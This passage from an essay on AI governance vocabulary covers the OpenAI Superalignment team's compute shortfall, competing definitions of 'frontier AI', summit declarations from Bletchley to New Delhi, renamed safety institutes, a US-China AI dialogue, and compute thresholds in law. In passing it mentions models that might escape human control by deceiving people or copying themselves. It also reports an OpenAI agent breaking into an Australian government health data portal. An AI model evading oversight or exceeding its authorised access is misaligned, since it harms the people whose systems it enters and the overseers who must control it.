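OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Citing about six anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to this and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One source said OpenAI had never told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team lasted ten months, so it could not have held OpenAI to the second schedule.

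OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and his sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Leike confirmed the shortage publicly when he resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other work.

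Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out their own view of safety. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theories about how to make more powerful future models safe.

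## "Frontier AI" enters policy, 2018 to 2024

By May 2024, when Altman and Brockman stressed the testing of new models, companies and officials already called the models they most wanted to test "frontier AI". Before 2023 the phrase had meant little more than advanced AI research. Between July and October of that year, researchers, companies and the British government adopted it as a policy term, but they used two definitions that cover different models.

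### Who used the phrase first

In October 2023 the British government published the agenda for the first day of its AI Safety Summit. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained on Twitter that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Another researcher asked him for a source. The exchange prompted Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, to search for the phrase's origin. Nerlich found it in news reports from 2018 that had nothing to do with OpenAI.

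Several early uses of "frontier AI" came from China or described its research. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* credited China with leading "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The first journal article Nerlich found, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers who wanted ethical rules for frontier AI in medicine. Another Chinese article from 2019, on finance, included expert systems in frontier AI even though programmers had been building them for decades.

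In these examples "frontier" is an ordinary adjective meaning "at the cutting edge", which the Oxford English Dictionary illustrates with a 1955 remark about guided missiles, and nobody was using it to define a category of models. Nerlich searched newspapers and academic journals, so she could have missed earlier uses inside companies, and she noted that the Chinese sources needed more research. Her evidence still shows that Stilgoe was wrong to credit OpenAI with coining the phrase, though he had some reason to connect it with the company, whose staff helped define it in 2023.

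### A definition based on danger

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published on 6 July, defined frontier AI as very capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Four of the paper's 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two worked at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes.

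Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating these models. A model may develop a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect. Once the model is in wide use, the developer can't reliably prevent people from misusing it. Copies can also spread quickly to people who get round the safeguards. The researchers thought punishing developers afterwards would be inadequate for harms this serious. They wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, which is why their definition says "could". Their examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a new chemical weapon and escaping human control through deception. They did not think any model in use at the time had reached this level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

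A regulator has the difficult task of estimating how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of what AI can do. A regulator might identify such work by looking for models trained with more computation than any system already in use.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can estimate this figure before training, and those that can pay for so much computation can probably afford to follow the rules. But a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve. If a new algorithm halves the computation an ability requires, a developer can achieve with 5 × 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶, and the model falls outside the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested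 that regulators could lower the threshold over time to compensate. They admitted that their main definition was too imprecise for regulation, and lawmakers later had to write more exact ones.

### How companies and the British government adopted it

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large models that can perform many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition doesn't mention danger, although the Forum's purpose was to promote safety.

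Read literally, the Frontier Model Forum's original definition excluded every existing model, because even the most advanced model can't exceed its own capabilities. Yet companies had to develop and deploy frontier models to join. The Forum's *Our mission* now avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute.

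The British government first used the term "foundation model", announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. According to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), the taskforce was supposed to develop "safe and reliable" models that would rival ChatGPT and give the country its own capability. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk, as the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records. The taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), called for a neutral third party to develop tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

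On the day of the renaming, the government used the definition based on danger (UKTN, 2023). The wording came almost unchanged from a blog post that three of the *Frontier AI Regulation* authors had written in July. By October the UK Government Office for Science (2023) was using what it called "the government's chosen definition", which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. This is close to the Forum's original wording, except that "match" lets existing models qualify. Officials said they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, but that doesn't explain why they dropped the reference to danger.

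### Where the two definitions disagree

| | Definition by danger | Definition by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it in 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues; the UK taskforce in September | The UK summit in October; the Frontier Model Forum, in a stricter form |
| What makes a model "frontier" | It could have abilities that endanger the public | It matches or exceeds today's best models |
| What a regulator must find out | What the model might be able to do | How the model compares with others |
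| When a model stops being "frontier" | When there is good evidence that it is safe, or when society can defend itself | When better models overtake it |

Suppose a company builds the world's most capable general-purpose model, and thorough tests then show that it can't help anyone make weapons or attack computer networks, and that it doesn't deceive its supervisors. By rank, it is a frontier model until its rivals catch up. Under the danger definition, it is a frontier model only until the test results are convincing, because before then it might have one of these abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to this case in 2023. It was one of the leading models, but Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model yet in use had the dangerous abilities they meant.

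Suppose the best model available at its release can guide a non-expert through making a new chemical weapon. Both definitions then count it as a frontier model. Two years later, a dozen models are better, so it is no longer a frontier model by rank. It still gives the same instructions, so it remains one under the danger definition unless society has found a way to protect itself. The threat may even have grown. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who advise governments on AI risk, points out that more people, with more varied aims, will presumably have access to models behind the frontier.

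Both definitions exclude some dangerous systems. In one experiment that Anderljung and colleagues describe, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The system was built for one kind of task, so it isn't "frontier AI" by either definition. Anderljung and colleagues left such narrow systems to more specific laws, while the British government added them to the summit's scope as a separate item.

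In 2023 the two definitions could serve almost the same purpose. Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking for potentially dangerous models among the most advanced ones. This approach works as long as each dangerous ability appears first in a leading model and regulators focus mainly on new releases, but it works less well as older models accumulate.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 69 terms for advanced AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the thing a law regulates no longer matches the harm the law was meant to prevent. One of its examples is American export controls from the 1990s. Officials first defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million operations a second, but ordinary computers improved so fast that the government had to change the figure six times in a decade.

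### What each group gained from the word

Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" narrowly because they wanted strict rules for a few expensive projects without burdening everyone who used AI. They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was already using it for a broader category in its AI Act.

The word "frontier" also marked companies as leaders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires members to prove that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so membership of this safety organisation also advertises a company's technical strength. "Frontier" had favourable associations in Washington too. The guide for policy advisers mentions President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a proposed law called the Endless Frontier Act, and suggests that such associations partly explain the Forum's name.

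This could be a mild case of strategic polysemy. A company that says it builds frontier models can gain prestige from one sense of the word and a reputation for responsibility from the other, without calling its own models dangerous. There is no direct evidence that the companies chose the word for this reason, and a definition by rank is also easier for an industry body to apply.

"AI safety" was too broad a theme for the British government's two-day summit of about 100 people. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government acknowledged that the term had no universally agreed definition and proposed one that included psychological and economic harm to individuals. It then used "frontier" to narrow the agenda to the misuse of AI, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination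 and job losses mainly to other international bodies and to national governments. Afterwards the government said that the summit's Bletchley Declaration set out an agreed "initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

The three groups also planned similar work under the heading of "frontier AI". Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities, the Forum promised a public library of such tests, and the taskforce was recruiting researchers to carry them out. The taskforce's advisers came from several social worlds and included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Paul Christiano, who had given alignment its narrow definition in 2018. A shared programme of tests is a better candidate for a boundary object than the phrase "frontier AI" alone.

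The word "frontier" probably did not create this cooperation. The government had announced the £100 million before it adopted the word, and the taskforce could have tested the same models under its old name. But the word did help set priorities, because it made the taskforce's attention to severe risks explicit and gave the summit a reason to concentrate on them.

### Three kinds of objection

In *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich (2024) objects to the word "frontier" itself, which she sees as a colonial metaphor that hides harms. In the subtitle, she calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". On this view, a more careful definition would not help, because people would still be using the metaphor.

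Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that frontiers have given Americans a "permission structure" for exploitation. Settlers treated inhabited land as empty and justified taking it as progress. During the California gold rush, miners trespassed on public land, and the authorities let them claim the minerals they found and even exploit the water rights.

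Schneier and Sanders compare data to that water. AI companies train models on often copyrighted material without establishing that this is legal, and the public has largely accepted it. OpenAI also paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse. Schneier and Sanders say this can't be equated with slavery, but they see the same readiness to build wealth by exploiting others. They also worry that Americans will treat AI as a contest with China in which ordinary rules do not apply. Their remedies include better conditions for data workers, publicly controlled AI models and limits on corporate profits.

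Schneier and Sanders explain well how a metaphor can excuse behaviour, but give little evidence that the frontier metaphor caused the companies' behaviour. Companies had commercial reasons to use cheap labour and free data whatever they called their models. The metaphor can also serve people who defend civil liberties on the internet. Schneier and Sanders mention that the founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation used it to name their organisation.

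Stilgoe complained about who had chosen the summit's subject. He thought the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary" and wanted the government to address people's actual hopes and fears. He and others planned a fringe event on topics such as policing, workers' rights and AI's effects on the climate. An essay from the European University Institute similarly argues that who defines the agenda of "frontier AI" and who controls the means of producing it are deeper questions than those about unexpected abilities and safety testing that dominated the summit.

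### The case for a narrow term

Defenders of the term give practical reasons for concentrating on the most advanced models. Nobody has experience with a new model's abilities, so tests can find dangers that existing laws and products have not yet faced. Only a few companies can afford to build such models, which makes supervision feasible. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that addressing dangers during development would help smaller firms build on these models with confidence. They asked governments to address the risks of existing AI urgently, and saw frontier regulation as an addition to that work.

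The British government similarly argued that the Bletchley summit complemented work on other harms already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* agrees. The UKTN opinion piece *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) argues that people should take warnings from industry leaders such as Sam Altman and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton at face value.

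The argument from existing work is a reasonable defence of a small meeting, but it depends on whether the other bodies can act as effectively as a summit that heads of government attend. The appeal to Altman's warnings is a weaker reply to Stilgoe, because Altman runs one of the companies whose influence worried Stilgoe. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that regulators would depend on companies for expertise and might end up favouring them, and recommended detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of their proposals took effect. Before the summit, the British government arranged official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, though most attendees had no seat at the summit.

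Replacing "frontier AI" with "highly capable foundation models", a near-synonym suggested in the guide for policy advisers, can help show whether an objection concerns the word or the policy. Helfrich's objection to the metaphor would disappear, though the harms she wants people to notice might not. Most of what Schneier and Sanders describe would be unchanged, including the low wages and the use of copyrighted work. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) makes this clearer by recommending tax, antitrust and environmental reforms that are not specific to AI. Stilgoe's point about the agenda would also still apply, because a government could let companies choose the topics under any name.

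Even people who support the policy have reason to object to the word "frontier". Most people understand it to mean the leading edge, so defining it by danger conflicts with ordinary usage, especially for an old model that is still dangerous. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that they may not read "frontier AI" as experts do. Unless a law defines the term, a court could exclude a model that its drafters were worried about, on the grounds that a newer one had overtaken it.

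## Government declarations and the renaming of safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Declarations on AI create no legal duties, so how a court might read a loose term matters less to the governments that sign them than to lawmakers. Diplomats also have long experience writing text that governments can sign while disagreeing about what it means. Four international summits produced such declarations between 2023 and 2026. Over the same period, Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, and the US government tried to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

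### How an ambiguous text works: Resolution 242

The best-known case of such constructive ambiguity is UN Security Council Resolution 242. In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in a six-day war with its neighbours. On 22 November the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, a British draft on the terms of peace.

The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because "territories" has no "the" or "all" before it, Israel could read the clause as requiring withdrawal from only some of them. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which would normally mean "from the occupied territories", and Arab governments took the clause to cover every one. Supporters of Israel's reading reply that the Council negotiated over the English draft, while those who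 favour the Arab reading cite the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador at the time, later said that the words were left out deliberately.

A resolution that settled the point would probably have failed. The one that passed gave later negotiators a common starting point, and Israel returned all of Sinai to Egypt under their 1979 treaty. But both sides still quote the resolution in the continuing dispute over the West Bank.

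Scholars of diplomacy disagree about whether ambiguous wording is worth using. Drazen Pehar's *Use of Ambiguities in Peace Agreements* (2001) explains that a mediator can use it when time is short and neither side will give up its main demand, because each side can read the wording in its own way. The usual objection is that the argument returns when the agreement has to be carried out, and each side then accuses the other of breaking its word.

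Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement shows both effects. The parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists expected the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to disarm as a condition of sharing power, while the republican party Sinn Féin thought it had promised only to try. The agreement held, but this dispute helped bring down the new government more than once, and the IRA didn't finish disarming until 2005.

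Delay also favours whoever can change the situation in the meantime. In a territorial dispute that is the side holding the land, and in AI it is the companies and countries building the most advanced systems.

Loose wording counts as constructive ambiguity only if the drafters intended it. Goldberg's account is good evidence that the wording of Resolution 242 was deliberately loose. Governments have published little about how they negotiated their AI declarations, so some of the loose phrases may have come from haste or a belief that the details did not matter.

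### Bletchley: "as appropriate act"

The groups of governments behind the AI texts changed a good deal from one summit to the next.

| Text | Who endorsed it | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
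| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at first count | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 international organisations at first count | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, commits its signatories to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The words "as appropriate" leave open what action would be appropriate and who decides. A government that hoped for binding international rules could treat the declaration as a first step towards them, while one that wanted only joint research could point to the commitment to "understand" the risks. The signatories also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, so two countries with opposite policies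 could both claim to be following the text.

The declaration accommodates both sides of the dispute over which harms "AI safety" covers. One paragraph lists fairness, bias and privacy among the issues it calls critically important. The next paragraph reserves "particular safety risks" for frontier AI and mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also refers to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". This resembles Christiano's definition of alignment, but he specified whose intent he meant, while the declaration's "human intent" could be that of the user, the developer or the public.

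The definition of frontier AI is grammatically ambiguous, which seems to come from clumsy drafting rather than diplomacy. It covers general-purpose models, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm, "which match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. If that condition applies only to general-purpose models, a program that can design poisons but do nothing else is included. If it applies to narrow systems too, somebody has to decide how to compare that program with a chatbot.

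Others described the agreement as stronger than it was. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The signatories had written only of a potential for catastrophic harm, which could fall well short of endangering humanity. The UK government, which hosted the summit, called the declaration a landmark that recognised "a shared consensus" on AI's opportunities and risks in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But the declaration listed a shared understanding of the risks among the things the countries still had to build.

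On the summit's second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China and the United States had both agreed to the broad text, but China was not in this smaller group. The first practical step came from governments that were mostly close partners already.

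### Seoul: "interrelated goals"

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul. The Australian government republished it, with an annex and the ministers' longer statement, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not listed as signatories of either the declaration or the ministers' statement.

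The leaders recognised that AI "safety, innovation, and inclusivity are interrelated goals". A safety researcher could take this to mean that innovation depends on safety, since nobody wants to use a dangerous product, while a minister who wanted fewer rules could take it as a warning that too much safety would hold innovation back. In the annex, the leaders called safety "a key element" of responsible innovation, which is closer to the first reading. Safety had been the subject of the Bletchley summit and was now one of three goals.

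The ministers were more specific about severe risks, which they wrote could come from a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wanted to prevent "misuse or misalignment", though they didn't define misalignment, and to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the same phrase that Kamala Harris had used in London six months earlier.

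The governments did not say how much risk is "severe". They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Governments with very different ideas about acceptable risk could sign because none had to name a figure yet. The Paris statement, nine months later, contained no thresholds, though companies had promised in Seoul to set their own.

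The annex led to something more durable, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In the annex, the leaders had declared an ambition to build an international network for "the science of AI safety". They suggested that members might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests together, but qualified several of these ideas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They also included "other relevant institutions" to allow for members without a safety institute. This let the EU take part through its AI Office, which enforces rules as well as studying models.

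This network is a much better candidate for a boundary object than any of the declarations, judged by the four questions drawn from the museum study. Its members could run the same test on the same model and compare results even if they disagreed about what "safety" should include.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

France and India chaired the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories of its statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) later put the total at 61.

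One of the statement's priorities is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". These adjectives can conflict, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download makes it more open but can no longer stop people from misusing it. The signatories did not rank the adjectives, so countries could sign whether they favoured open models or feared them. "Open" may also mean that the technology is available to poorer countries, whether or not anyone publishes the models.

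J.D. Vance, the US vice president, spoke at the summit on its final day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained about European rules that were costly for American companies. He also said AI should be free of ideological bias and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

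The US government did not explain its objections to the text in detail, so the speech is the best evidence of them. The Trump administration was then withdrawing from international climate policy and ending federal diversity programmes, which made a statement titled "inclusive and sustainable" hard to sign. The call for stronger international governance of AI would have been another obstacle.

A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain was therefore objecting partly to vagueness that other governments may have found convenient, while the United States seems to have objected to what the words meant. A looser text might have satisfied the United States but would have been even less acceptable to Britain.

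Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks and that many experts worried about deeper divisions between countries.

### The institutes drop the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In December the international network of these institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Readers can use official announcements to compare what each body was supposed to do before and after the change.

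| Body | Stated remit at its launch | Stated remit under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute (November 2023; renamed February 2025) | Risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| US institute (November 2023; renamed June 2025) | Standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content; study of known and emerging harms | Tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; study of foreign models; resistance to foreign regulation of US technology |
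| International network (November 2024; renamed December 2025) | Research, testing and guidance on AI safety, with wider participation | The science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |

Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", and much of it didn't. From the start, the institute had tested how useful models were for making weapons and attacking computers, and it continued to do so. It also continued research that the new name doesn't obviously cover. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, and that month its researchers published large experiments on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

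When the government launched the institute in 2023, it named bias among the harms the institute would explore. In February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias and would gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. The explicit instruction on bias would have narrowed the institute's remit even if its name had stayed the same.

The change went further in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as an end to censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. CAISI kept its predecessor's role as the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and it still tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. But it also had to compare American systems with those of rivals. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their performance,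 cost and security, and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The earlier institute had tested American models before release, mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's remit could matter more than "innovation" in its name. An official could use "demonstrable" to exclude permanent loss of human control, the risk that Critch and Krueger cared about most, because nobody has demonstrated such a loss. An official could also decide that experiments on deceptive models are enough to demonstrate the risk.

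These changes gave people who had wanted "AI safety" to concentrate on severe dangers much of what they wanted, although the renamed institutes dropped the word "safety". People who had wanted governments to count discrimination as a safety problem did not get even that change in focus. The institutes did not settle the argument about what safety means, since a government can stop using a term because it is politically awkward.

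The British change from "safety" to "security" is also hard to express in some languages. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, and the French *sécurité* covers much of both. France's own institute, created a few weeks before Kyle's announcement, has *sécurité* in its name, so a change like Britain's would not have required a different word.

### New Delhi: a text everyone could sign

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's name used "Impact" where Bletchley's had used "Safety". The Week reported that earlier summits had emphasized frontier risks, while India emphasized development.

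The United States and Britain both signed this time. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) listed them with China and the EU among 88 countries that adopted the New Delhi declaration. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) more precisely reported 86 countries and two international organisations. After more joined, Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 91 endorsements.

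The preamble to *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. The signatories then say they believe that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". "Best" suggests that AI benefiting only a few countries would still do some good, while "only" makes sharing a condition. The meaning of sharing is also unclear. For a poorer country, it might mean access to computing power or to models that local researchers can change. An American company could say that it shares the benefits by selling its products everywhere, and China could say that its companies share them by letting people download their models.

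The opening already appeared in a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels nine days before the declaration's date (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so it was not a last-minute compromise. Comparing all the drafts would show which phrases governments disputed.

None of the signatories had to give up much. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) described the principles as voluntary, and Vikaspedia reported that the declaration stressed respect for national sovereignty. Safety remained in one of its seven themes, on secure and trusted systems. The other themes included economic growth and access to AI resources. Such a text is easier for the United States to sign than one calling for stronger international governance, though this is an inference from the wording, not a reason American officials gave.

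The most concrete result was investment pledged outside the declaration. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) quoted India's technology minister as saying that the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments.

Wide agreement on the New Delhi text required less compromise than agreement on Resolution 242 did. The Security Council's members disagreed about a particular withdrawal, and their wording let them begin talks on it. The governments in New Delhi did not have to agree on any particular act, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of cooperation.

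### One dialogue with two names

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described "a dialogue on artificial intelligence". The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. It also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

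The Chinese government's later statements don't show a change in its vocabulary. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compared the two governments' accounts and found them similar in substance. China's foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". As with Resolution 242, there are two official versions, but here they differ in the name, and each government can present the agreement at home in its own terms.

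"Super intelligence" could still cause confusion about the dialogue's scope. President Trump appears to use it as a grander name for AI. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team, however, it used "superintelligence" for systems much smarter than humans, which do not yet exist. The incidents that made the dialogue urgent involved existing AI agents, including an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health data portal.

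Both meanings of "superintelligence" appear in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article from VOA, America's government-funded international broadcaster. In it Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good", and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". They probably disagree about policy, but the quotations alone can't show how much, because Ansari means only one possible form of the technology that Trump is praising as a whole. VOA uses "SI" in the headline and much of the article, but it has to explain that people commonly call the technology AI, and its reporters still write "AI" in places. By Pinch and Bijker's measure, the new term is far from established.

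The more serious ambiguity concerns the word "incident". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that it gave no starting date for the channel and specified neither the incidents that would justify using it nor the information each side would share. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different cases in mind:

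- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the likely trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents during research.

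An agent that enters a government website without damaging anything would meet Triolo's description but not Chan's. A deliberate attack is an even harder case, because the country responsible would have to report its own attack.

Mainly economic officials run the US-China talks on AI. In September the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their existing arrangements for trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as leaders of the talks. Bessent said before the November summit that he expected the countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The safety institutes were set up to do similar work, so their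 technical staff may become useful to the dialogue whatever the institutes are called.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans must take part in "any military decisions", while in the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target during an operation a general has approved would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

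VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, noted that China's foreign ministry had mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It contrasted this with November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

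Neither agreement has slowed the competition between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

UDN reported that the governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November, and AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December. If the talks are to produce a working channel, the officials will have to agree on what "incident" means. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

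## Legal definitions of frontier and general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

A law with penalties has to specify which AI models it covers more precisely than a declaration does, because developers need to know whether it applies to them. Between October 2023 and July 2026, officials and legislators in Washington, Brussels, California, New York and Illinois wrote definitions of the models they most wanted to supervise. They had to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, which developers to exempt and which harms to name. Most of them measured training compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), but they set different thresholds and had different harms in mind.

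### What the texts cover

| Text | Term | Training compute | Cost or revenue test | Harm | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | 2 August 2025 |
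| California SB 1047 | Covered model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Never; vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | 1 January 2026 |
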